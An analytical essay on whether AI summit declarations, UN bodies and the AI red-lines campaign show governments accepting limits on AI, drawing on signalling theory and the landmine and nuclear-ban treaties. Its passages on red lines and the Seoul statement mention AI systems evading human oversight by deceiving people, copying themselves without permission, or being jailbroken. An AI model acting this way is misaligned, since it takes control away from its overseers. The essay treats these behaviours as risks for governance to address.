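# AI summits and the UN red-lines campaign as evidence of how governments view limits on AI

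## The summit series, the UN bodies and the meaning of a red line

AI summits are international meetings where heads of government, ministers, technology companies and researchers discuss how to develop and govern artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Over the same period, the United Nations created two bodies for AI, and civil-society organisations began a campaign for "red lines", international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI.

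Whether these events show governments moving towards limits on AI or away from them depends a good deal on what kind of text a government endorsed, who wrote it, and what would happen to a government that ignored it. A limit here means any agreed restriction on building, releasing or using AI, from a duty to report accidents to an outright ban.

### How an AI summit works

The summit series has no treaty or permanent organisation behind it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, describes an improvised arrangement in which each host chooses the guests and sets the agenda. There is no secretariat to keep records and follow up on promises, as there is in other international bodies.

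For the first day at Bletchley, the UK invited 27 other countries, the European Union, companies and outside experts. The UK government's attendee list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement published by the UK government, lists the participants in the smaller second day as leaders from ten countries and the EU, together with ten AI companies. China is on the first day's list of countries but not the second day's. A country may be missing from a summit text because its government refused or only because the host did not ask it.

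Officials do most of the work on a closing declaration before the leaders arrive. Typically the host's staff write a draft, and the invited governments' "sherpas" (the personal representatives who prepare a summit for a head of state or government) ask for changes until nearly everyone can accept the wording. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day, which they could hardly have done without negotiating beforehand. The procedure favours cautious language, since the host wants many governments to endorse the text and each can press for deletions. A government that still dislikes the result can decline to endorse it. Governments can also join later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024.

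Because the host has so much control, the summits differ in ways that have little to do with the guests' opinions. Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" about the most advanced systems. France held an "AI Action Summit", added tracks on subjects such as the future of work and culture, and expected more than 90 countries. India chose the name "AI Impact Summit". If a later declaration contains less about danger than an earlier one, governments may have changed their minds, but the cause may equally be a new host and a longer guest list.

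### What binds a government

A treaty is a written agreement between states that they intend international law to govern. After signing a treaty, a state usually has to ratify it, which often requires a vote in parliament, and the treaty must enter into force before it binds the state. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty of this kind.

Summit declarations are not legally binding. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments "resolve" to cooperate and "affirm" that safety matters. They undertake to act "as appropriate" and accept that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The declaration has no article on ratification, no court to hear complaints and no penalties, so a government that did nothing afterwards would break no law.

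The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November 2026, uses firmer language, but it too lacks any provision for ratification or enforcement. Its signatories repeatedly "commit" to things, including a common framework for evaluating advanced models. Chief executives signed it alongside heads of government, which is not how states make treaties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a campaigning research group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

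Lawyers call such commitments "soft law". Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that companies and civil society may take part in it, but states remain the decisive actors because they control the agenda, the negotiation and what happens afterwards. A declaration can therefore be used as evidence about governments, even though it obliges them to do very little.

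Soft law does sometimes have an effect. In Seoul, governments got AI companies to promise that they would present frameworks for managing risk by the next summit, in Paris. Velasco and colleagues count this use of the next summit as a deadline among the main strengths of the series. But the pressure to meet the deadline comes from the risk of embarrassment, so a government or company that does not mind being embarrassed can ignore it.

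All 193 member states belong to the United Nations by right, so no host can exclude a rival, as a summit host can. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly. Assembly resolutions addressed to states are recommendations, but the Assembly can decide matters within the organisation, including the creation of new bodies. On 26 August 2025 it created two, neither of which can give orders to a state or a company. UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*, an overview from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, describes them as a Scientific Panel of 40 experts that will assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, and a Global Dialogue, a recurring meeting on AI governance open to every member state.

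Under the UN Charter, all member states must carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council could in principle impose a binding limit on AI. But a decision on a matter of substance needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, could therefore each block such a limit. The Council held an open debate on AI and international security on 24 September 2025, but speeches in an open debate are not binding.

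### The sequence of events, 2023–2026

Two of the texts have confusingly similar names. The Paris statement is the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence" of February 2025, which the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The Paris Call is the text of November 2026, whose signatories include the United Kingdom and the chief executives. The French president's office published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government called it a "declaration".

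In autumn 2026, world leaders also issued a joint statement outside any summit. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them at the launch, and that the statement creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds.

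| Date | Event | Who took part | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit (South Korea and UK as hosts) | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement | Ministerial statement; voluntary company commitments |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Host expected more than 90 countries | Paris statement, without US and UK signatures |
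| 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly decision | Open to all 193 member states | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue |
| 22 September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Prominent individuals and organisations, not governments | Appeal for an international agreement by the end of 2026 |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Governments, companies and researchers, with India as host | Summit declaration |
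| July 2026 | First full session of the Global Dialogue | Open to all UN member states | Discussion among governments |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Joint statement, open to further names |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies | Joint declaration |

### Limits, risk thresholds and red lines

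Most of the limits in these texts are milder than a ban. For example, in September 2026 the leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release. Such a rule restricts developers, who cannot release a model until it has been tested, but it does not rule out any model or use.

A risk threshold is a stated level of capability or danger at which a developer or a state must take a set action. For example, the threshold might be the point at which a model could give a non-expert real help in making a biological weapon. A model that tests above that level does not become illegal, but the developer must act before releasing it, such as by adding safeguards, or hold back the release. At Seoul the governments agreed to work on identifying such thresholds for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The category changes as the technology advances, because the standard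 in the Bletchley text is what "today's most advanced models" can do.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines defines red lines as bans on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". One example is a ban on giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. No amount of testing or safeguards would make a banned use or behaviour permissible, which is the practical difference between a red line and a threshold.

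Supporters of red lines do not always distinguish thresholds from prohibitions. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that explains the campaign, lists the Seoul agreement on thresholds under multilateral red lines. Counting this way overstates how many prohibitions governments have accepted. The distinction also matters when judging whether governments are "moving towards limits". The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* pointed out that the September 2026 statement does not outright suggest slowing AI development. The leaders who signed it asked for more testing and reporting, which a government can support while opposing every ban.

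### Uses and behaviours

A red line can either forbid people to use AI for a certain purpose (a use red line) or forbid AI systems that do a certain thing (a behaviour red line). The essay on the OECD site illustrates both with surveillance. Under a use red line, nobody may deploy an AI system for mass surveillance of a public square, even if the system is technically able to watch it. Under a behaviour red line, developers must build the system so that it cannot conduct public surveillance, even when a user asks it to watch the street for an innocent purpose.

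Enforcement differs between rules on use and rules on behaviour. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by a group of its advisers that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, notes that rules on use typically work by punishing violators afterwards, as most laws on human conduct do. Rules on behaviour may need requirements that apply before anyone deploys the system. For this to work, the group wrote, the forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, and it conceded that some popular candidates for red lines do not meet this standard. For example, what counts as advice on building a weapon of mass destruction depends on what the person asking already knows and intends.

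Some behaviours are easier to define than others. Self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself without human approval, involves identifiable actions that a tester can look for. "Power-seeking" is much vaguer, because a system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task could be said to have sought power. The essay on the OECD site proposes defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case.

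Even a well-defined red line raises a problem of proof. An investigator can show that someone has broken a use red line by finding one instance, and deployments tend to leave traces such as contracts, cameras and victims. Compliance with a behaviour red line is harder to prove, because the developer has to establish that no input will make the system do the forbidden thing. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), puts that burden on developers, who could meet it with rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

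For systems built on large language models, the essay on the OECD site concludes that developers "probably" cannot do this at present. Nobody can trace in enough detail why such a model produces a given output. Testing a sample of prompts does not settle the matter either, because attackers search for "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and a low failure rate on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that no jailbreak exists. The essay argues that regulators should set the requirement anyway, as they do for nuclear plants, and leave developers to find designs that satisfy it. This position is coherent, but a rule that no current system can meet would, if enforced, keep current systems off the market, and a government with a large AI industry will recognize this before it signs.

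One way around the difficulty is to regulate capability instead, by requiring developers to demonstrate before a model reaches the market that it lacks a specified dangerous capability. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the international debate as largely focused on this approach. It is probably easier to test whether a model can do something than whether it ever will, although failing to draw out a capability does not prove that it is absent.

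An international agreement also requires each state to trust the others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The report sets a high bar because it assumes that the likely cheats are well-resourced. For instance, verification and enforcement should make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. With a behaviour red line, a state would have to be convinced both that a rival's developers had tested their systems properly and that no untested system was running somewhere else. Use red lines can also be hard to check. Nuclear command systems are among the most secret systems a state has, and outsiders could hardly inspect one to confirm that a human still makes the decision.

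## What a signature, a refusal or a vote can reveal about a government

Governments' intentions are hard to observe, so anyone who wants to know whether a government would accept a binding limit on AI has to infer the answer from its public acts. A public act can have several causes. A government may sign a declaration because it wants limits, because its allies are signing, or because refusing would embarrass the host. Scholars of international relations studied this problem long before AI, mainly through crises in which one state had to judge whether another state's threat was a bluff.

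### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. A government can announce that it will fight even if it is bluffing, so the announcement gives listeners little reason to change their minds. A costly signal is an act that a bluffer would be unlikely to perform because they would lose something by it. With AI, the bluffer is a government that opposes limits but wants to look cooperative.

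*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can "tie hands" by making a commitment so public that voters at home would punish them for backing out, a penalty they avoid if they follow through. Or they can "sink costs" by paying at the start, for example by mobilizing troops. A government ties its hands when it writes an AI ban into domestic law, and sinks costs when it pays for a national inspectorate.

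Politicians seem to read signals roughly as the theory assumes. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon's *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* reports a survey experiment in which both kinds of signal affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged a state's resolve. The experiment did not test promises to accept limits, so the result applies to AI only by analogy.

Joining an agreement can also signal that a state is reliable, if joining requires a sacrifice. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, models a state that decides whether to join an institution and a second state that must then decide whether to cooperate with it, without knowing whether the first is reliable. In an invented example, a reliable state gains 6 from lasting cooperation, while a state that joins and then cheats gains 4 after its punishment. If joining requires no sacrifice, both kinds of state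 join and the second state learns nothing. If a state must give up 5 to join, a reliable state still gains 1 but a cheat loses 1, so only reliable states join. If it must give up 7, neither kind joins. For joining to show that a state is reliable, the sacrifice has to be larger than what a cheat would gain and smaller than what a reliable state would gain.

Summit declarations are non-binding, so signing one demands little of a government. Treaties demand more, but much of that comes after signing. Martin cites a study by Yoram Haftel of treaties in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. These treaties affected foreign investment only when both countries had ratified them, which suggests that investors gave little weight to a signature alone.

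Even a ratified treaty may reveal more about a government than it changes. Jana von Stein, whose work Martin also reviews, studied an article of the International Monetary Fund's treaty under which members give up certain currency restrictions. She concluded that the article mostly separated states that could easily comply from those that could not, and did little to constrain them. This is discouraging for campaigners, who want treaties to change behaviour, but an observer who only wants to know which governments are willing can still learn a lot from who joins.

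Even cheap talk can arguably carry information. In the model in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010), a threatened state can build arms, look for new allies or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. Diplomatic statements by an adversary can change what the state believes about the adversary's intentions. On this reasoning, a hostile statement is easy to make but may later harm the government that made it, because of how others react. An open refusal at a summit is somewhat similar, since it can annoy the host and the government's own allies.

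### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain government would accept a binding limit on AI. In this example, governments that would accept one are supporters, and the rest are opponents. All the figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

In a hypothetical example, a summit host offers a vague declaration to 100 governments that support limits on AI and 100 that oppose them. Supporters sign 95% of the time, and opponents, who lose almost nothing by signing, sign 90% of the time. Of the 185 signatories, 95 would be supporters, so a signature raises the estimated probability that a government supports limits only from 50% to about 51%. Of the 15 governments that refuse, five would be supporters, so a refusal lowers the probability to about 33%.

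Later the same governments vote on a specific ban, worded so that others can verify whether a state complies. Supporters vote for it 80% of the time and opponents 20%. A yes vote now raises the estimated probability that a government is a supporter from 50% to 80%.

| What the government does | Supporters who would do it | Opponents who would do it | Estimate afterwards (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
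| Signs the vague declaration | 95% | 90% | about 51% |
| Refuses to sign it | 5% | 10% | about 33% |
| Votes for the specific ban | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Does not vote for the ban | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is about 1.06 for the signature and 4 for the yes vote. The observer multiplies the starting odds (1 to 1 here) by this ratio. A signature on a declaration that nearly everyone signs is weak evidence, however warm the declaration's language. Even four such signatures in a row, if independent, would raise the estimate only from 50% to about 55%.

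The starting estimate also matters, because one good signal should not outweigh a long record in the other direction. If the observer had good reason to put the chance at 10%, perhaps because the government had just repealed its own AI rules, the same yes vote would raise it to about 31%.

Voting procedure also affects how much a vote reveals about a government. In a recorded vote, the UN lists each state's position, so an opponent has to publicly choose between yes, no and abstention. When the General Assembly adopts a text by consensus, no state has to declare a position, and an opponent that finds the text harmless can stay silent. Even a recorded yes to a strictly worded resolution commits a government to less than ratifying a treaty with the same wording.

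### When a government gives its reasons

A government may refuse to sign because it finds the text too restrictive or because it finds it too weak. Suppose that, among the 15 refusals in the example, four of the five supporters and one of the ten opponents call the declaration too weak, while the other supporter and the other nine opponents call it too restrictive. Hearing "too weak" then raises the estimated chance that a government is a supporter to 80%, and hearing "too restrictive" lowers it to 10%. So a refusal that was mild evidence against a government's willingness can, once the government explains it, count as strongly in its favour as a yes vote on a ban. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the two refusals in Paris as the same, because the British complaint was nearer to "too weak" and the American one to "too restrictive".

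A stated reason is weak evidence on its own, because an opponent that wants to avoid criticism can say it was hoping for something more ambitious. If five of the ten opponents did so, four supporters and five opponents would call the text "too weak", and the estimate would be about 44%, slightly below where it started. The reason is therefore worth checking against the government's conduct: whether it proposed stronger wording during the negotiation, has passed stronger rules at home, or endorsed a stricter text when another government offered one.

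### How a norm spreads

Governments also watch each other, which the example so far has left out. A declaration that reveals little about any one signatory may still help build a norm, a shared expectation about what states may do. States feel obliged to follow a norm or to give an excuse for breaking it.

*Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), gives the best-known account of how norms spread among governments. It describes three stages. First, campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", name a problem and persuade some governments to act on it. Once enough governments have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" begins, in which others follow quickly, often without much pressure from their own citizens. In the last stage, governments take the norm for granted and stop debating it, as with the immunity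 of medical staff in war.

Women's suffrage shows how uneven the pace of change can be. By 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention, a founding event of the American women's movement, twenty countries had given women the vote. About 48 more did so over the next two decades.

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest two conditions for the tipping point. It rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm, which today would mean about 65 members of the United Nations. It also requires support from some "critical" states, though not all of them. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, as with a producer of a weapon that a treaty would ban.

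Neither rule predicts whether a particular norm will tip. The two scholars say that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to tell in advance when one will, and that many new norms never reach a tipping point. The tipping-point idea also applies only if governments have adopted the norm itself. If 65 governments sign a text saying that AI should be safe, they have not adopted any prohibition.

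Finnemore and Sikkink argue that governments joining during the cascade stage of the life cycle do so partly to conform, to look legitimate and to be well thought of. A late signature is therefore weaker evidence than an early one that the government itself wanted the limit, because early signers had no crowd to follow. It is better evidence that the norm has become hard to refuse.

### Arguing against a norm

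Governments also dispute norms openly, which scholars call contestation. Some of these disputes suggest that the norm has influence. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States explaining why it needed to keep landmines in South Korea. They argue that it would have had no need to justify the mines without an emerging norm against them.

Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, distinguish disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity. A government disputes application when it accepts the rule but says that it does not cover the present case or requires something different here. It disputes validity when it says that there should be no such rule. On their account, disputes over validity tend to weaken a norm, while disputes over application can even strengthen it, because arguing clarifies the rule. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff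 and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, similarly find that norms stay robust when challengers contest only their application, provided that the dispute does not become permanent.

Some scholars disagree and treat contestation in general as a sign of decay. The distinction can also be hard to apply. Lesch and colleagues acknowledge that a government may present a deeper attack as a question of interpretation, or weaken a rule one exception at a time.

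Two case studies by Lesch and colleagues suggest that fair procedure affects whether a challenge to an international rule spreads. After the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009, African governments began to challenge the duty to prosecute. The court and the UN Security Council did not respond to their criticism, and the challenge hardened and spread across the continent. By contrast, the American challenge to the ban on torture during the "war on terror" did not spread to other states. Lesch and colleagues think the UN's Committee against Torture helped to contain that challenge by leaving room for argument. If the same holds for AI, governments that had no part in drafting a limit may object first to how it was drafted and later to the limit itself.

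If praise and criticism of a norm both show that it is strong, no evidence could count against it. The Korean example avoids this problem because the United States was asking for an exception, and governments only ask for exceptions to rules that others expect them to follow. A government that says no international body should restrict AI at all is not asking for an exception. Its speech is evidence that it opposes the proposal, as well as evidence that it thinks the proposal is worth opposing.

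### The landmine ban of 1997

Supporters of AI red lines can point to two campaigns that, without the support of the leading military powers, won treaties banning a weapon. The first, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, was a coalition of civil-society groups that lobbied for the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. The treaty forbids states to use, stockpile, produce or transfer antipersonnel mines and requires them to clear mined land.

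The spread of the landmine ban fits the norm life cycle well. By Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 60 states, about a third of all states, supported the ban by May 1997. France and Britain, which both produced mines, began to support it in mid-1997, and more than 120 states signed the treaty in December. The United States had favoured a ban at first but then refused the treaty, and the others went ahead without it.

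The political scientist Adam Bower (2015), in *Norms without the great powers*, places the mine ban among several major treaties that states made without the United States, China, India and Russia, and often against their opposition. As E-International Relations' review *Norms Without the Great Powers* summarizes his later book, a number of the states that stayed out could not simply ignore the norm. They partly adapted to the ban and said that they would support a complete prohibition at some point. But Bower also found that some tried to get round the treaty through other legal arrangements with narrower rules.

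Current figures support a modest version of this claim. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which presents the campaign's annual monitoring report, counts 162 states bound by the treaty. More than 30 states remain outside it, and 15 of those produce antipersonnel mines or keep the option of producing them. The rest may have been influenced by the norm, or may have no use for mines. Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia are all outside the treaty and have used antipersonnel mines recently.

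The adaptation can also be reversed. The United States limited its own use of mines for a time without joining the treaty, so no treaty obligation prevented it from lifting those limits. The Trump administration did so in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

The treaty has also lost members. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal between June and August 2025. The treaty allowed them to leave six months later. These were the first withdrawals in its history. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reported that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and remains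 a party, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension.

The five governments that left the treaty cited the security situation in their region, which is closer to claiming an exception than to saying that mines are acceptable everywhere. At least 22 other member states expressed concern, and several formally objected to Ukraine's suspension. By the standards of the literature on norm contestation, the norm has survived. But a ban "under any circumstances" is supposed to apply in the circumstances these governments cited. Contracts for millions of mines are also a costly signal, and a stronger one than signing the treaty was.

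### The nuclear-weapons ban of 2017

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. States adopted it on 7 July 2017 and it entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons led the civil-society effort. The treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026. The president of the General Assembly said there that 75 states had joined and another 26 had signed but not ratified, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

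The nuclear ban treaty has seventy-five members, well over a third of the world's states. Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that a treaty's entry into force may be a rough sign that it has reached critical mass, and this treaty entered into force almost six years ago. Yet there has been no cascade among nuclear-armed states. Their second rule, about critical states, is the better guide here, because the nuclear ban has no member comparable to France or Britain, which both joined the mine ban.

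States outside the ban treaty show little sign of restraint either. In an April 2026 interview, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described a "quantitative increase of nuclear capabilities in all nuclear weapon states" (The Straits Times, *Crunch nuclear proliferation meeting at UN amid raging global wars*). France had announced the month before that it would enlarge its arsenal. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that in May governments failed for the third time running to agree a final document at a review of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every state has joined. Arsenals might have grown faster without the ban, and Nakamitsu blamed geopolitical tension, but there is very little evidence so far that the ban has changed the behaviour of nuclear-armed states.

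### Whether such treaties bind only those with nothing to give up

Critics object that weapons bans attract states that never had the weapon and do not want it. By the logic of costly signals, a state with no nuclear weapons, no plans for any and no nuclear-armed ally signals little by renouncing them. However, Nakamitsu told members of the nuclear ban treaty in March 2025 that joining "sends an important signal", according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025).

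The objection is stronger against the nuclear ban than against the mine ban. Under the mine ban, France and Britain gave up a weapon they made. Poland and Finland evidently gave something up too, since they now want to have mines again. But the nuclear ban also restricts states without nuclear weapons. Members may not allow nuclear weapons on their territory or help others with prohibited activities, so a country that hosts an ally's warheads would have to send them away.

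The same vote on AI can therefore mean different things from different governments. A state with no company able to build frontier models loses almost nothing by voting to ban a dangerous kind of model. If governments in that position that oppose the ban would vote yes 70% of the time instead of 20%, a yes vote moves the estimate in the worked example from 50% to only about 53%. Almost any government could be giving something up by voting to ban mass surveillance, because almost any government can buy the cameras and software. The same is true of the cheap drones at issue in the talks on autonomous weapons.

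## What the summit declarations committed states to, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Each of the four AI summits produced a declaration for a broad group of governments, and none of the declarations contains a prohibition. The Seoul text is more specific about danger than the Bletchley one. The Paris text hardly mentions danger, and the New Delhi text omits it almost entirely.

At Bletchley in November 2023, governments acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might not do what its makers want. The governments made modest commitments to develop their own risk-based policies, support a network of research on frontier safety, and meet again in 2024. They asked developers to be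 open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but only to a "context-appropriate" degree.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is more concrete. The ministers replaced the word "catastrophic" with "severe" when describing risks, and gave two examples. A model might help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

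The Paris statement of February 2025 mentions neither example. In the copy of the AI Action Summit (2025) text on the Canadian prime minister's website, the signatories set out six priorities, including wider access to AI, environmental sustainability and good conditions for innovation. The only risks they promise to address are risks to "information integrity", meaning roughly the spread of false or manipulated content. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

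| Text | Date | Who endorsed it | Catastrophic harm or loss of control | Threshold or prohibition | Promised by a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Both | Neither | Another meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul ministerial statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "Severe" risks, including evasion of human oversight | A plan to identify thresholds; no prohibition | Proposals on thresholds before the French summit |
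| Paris statement | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Neither | Neither | Nothing |
| New Delhi Declaration | 18–19 February 2026 | 89 countries and two international organisations, after late additions | Neither | Neither | Nothing |

A crude word count is consistent with this. "Risk" and its compounds occur 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, 22 times in the Seoul ministerial statement, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi Declaration. The later texts are shorter, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

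The first three summits also left out military AI. A footnote in the French presidency's version of the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) restricts the statement to civil applications, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". A government could therefore sign all three summits' declarations without taking a position on AI in nuclear command, one of the best-known candidates for a red line.

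### Why the counts differ

Published counts of the signatories often disagree, usually for harmless reasons. For Bletchley, 29 can mean the original 28 countries plus the EU, or 29 countries after New Zealand joined. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, gives 27 countries in attendance, which probably excludes the host.

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ten countries were the same ones that had met on the second day at Bletchley. The ministerial group was nearly the same as the full Bletchley list, with Mexico and New Zealand added and Brazil, China and Ireland missing.

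The French presidency's list of Paris signatories, dated 11 February 2025, has 58 lines for countries, but it repeats Estonia and omits Cambodia. The Canadian copy corrects both errors and lists 58 countries. The French list also includes 15 signatories that are not countries, such as UNESCO, the AI company Hugging Face and the European consumer organisation BEUC. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a total of 61 countries and regional blocs, compared with 60 in the Canadian copy.

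Counts of the New Delhi declaration's backers range from 86 to 91, depending on the date and on whether they include international organisations. On 21 February 2026, Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency), for a total of 88. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to the news report *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The copy on an Indian embassy's website lists 87 countries because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported "89 countries and the EU", which leaves out only the agricultural fund.

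Nineteen countries, including France, Germany, India, Japan and Singapore, endorsed all four texts, as did the EU. That count includes New Zealand, which signed the Bletchley Declaration late. Since the texts differ so much, these governments were evidently willing to sign whatever each host had prepared, and their signatures are little evidence of which version they preferred.

### The thresholds that governments promised in Seoul

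The plan to agree thresholds came closer to a limit than anything else in the four declarations, and it had a deadline. But the ministers wrote only that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration", so a government that produced nothing by the deadline would not have broken a commitment.

The UK government, as host, described the plan more boldly in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announcing that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, explained that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won’t release their models", while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". Under this arrangement, a government threshold would only identify a danger. The ministers did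 not agree on what anybody would have to do when a model crossed it. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* nevertheless described the 27 nations as setting "red lines", confusing thresholds with prohibitions as some campaigners have.

Nine months later, the Paris statement contained no threshold and no proposal for one. Its signatories commended the safety work of Bletchley and Seoul, then wrote, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic drafting, to note something is to acknowledge it without endorsing it.

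Governments kept discussing AI governance in the meantime. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the Indian official Abhishek Singh and the French official Henri Verdier, describes a working group the two chaired, which met for seven months before the Paris summit. Its members were 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations. They looked for points of consensus and tried to map the fields and needs of AI governance, from technical standards to safety frameworks and ethics guidelines. This mapping is much less contentious than deciding how dangerous a model must be before someone has to act.

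The New Delhi Declaration does not mention thresholds either. If the governments ever developed the proposals they had planned in Seoul, the next two summit declarations did not take them up. Nine governments returned to joint evaluation of models in the Paris Call of November 2026.

### What the companies promised, and what they delivered

On 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers signed their statement, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from the United States, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary but more precise than the ministers' statement.

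Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it reduced them, and monitor how close its models came to them. It would explain in advance which safeguards would keep the risk below those thresholds. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue to develop and release it only if it judged the remaining risk low enough. If no safeguard sufficed, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish a framework setting out these measures by the summit in France.

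The promise about the extreme case is the nearest thing to a red line in the record of the four summits. But each company chooses its own threshold, tests its own model and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and to choose thresholds so that it should be possible to assess whether they have been breached. They also reserved the right to change their approach, provided they publicly explained why.

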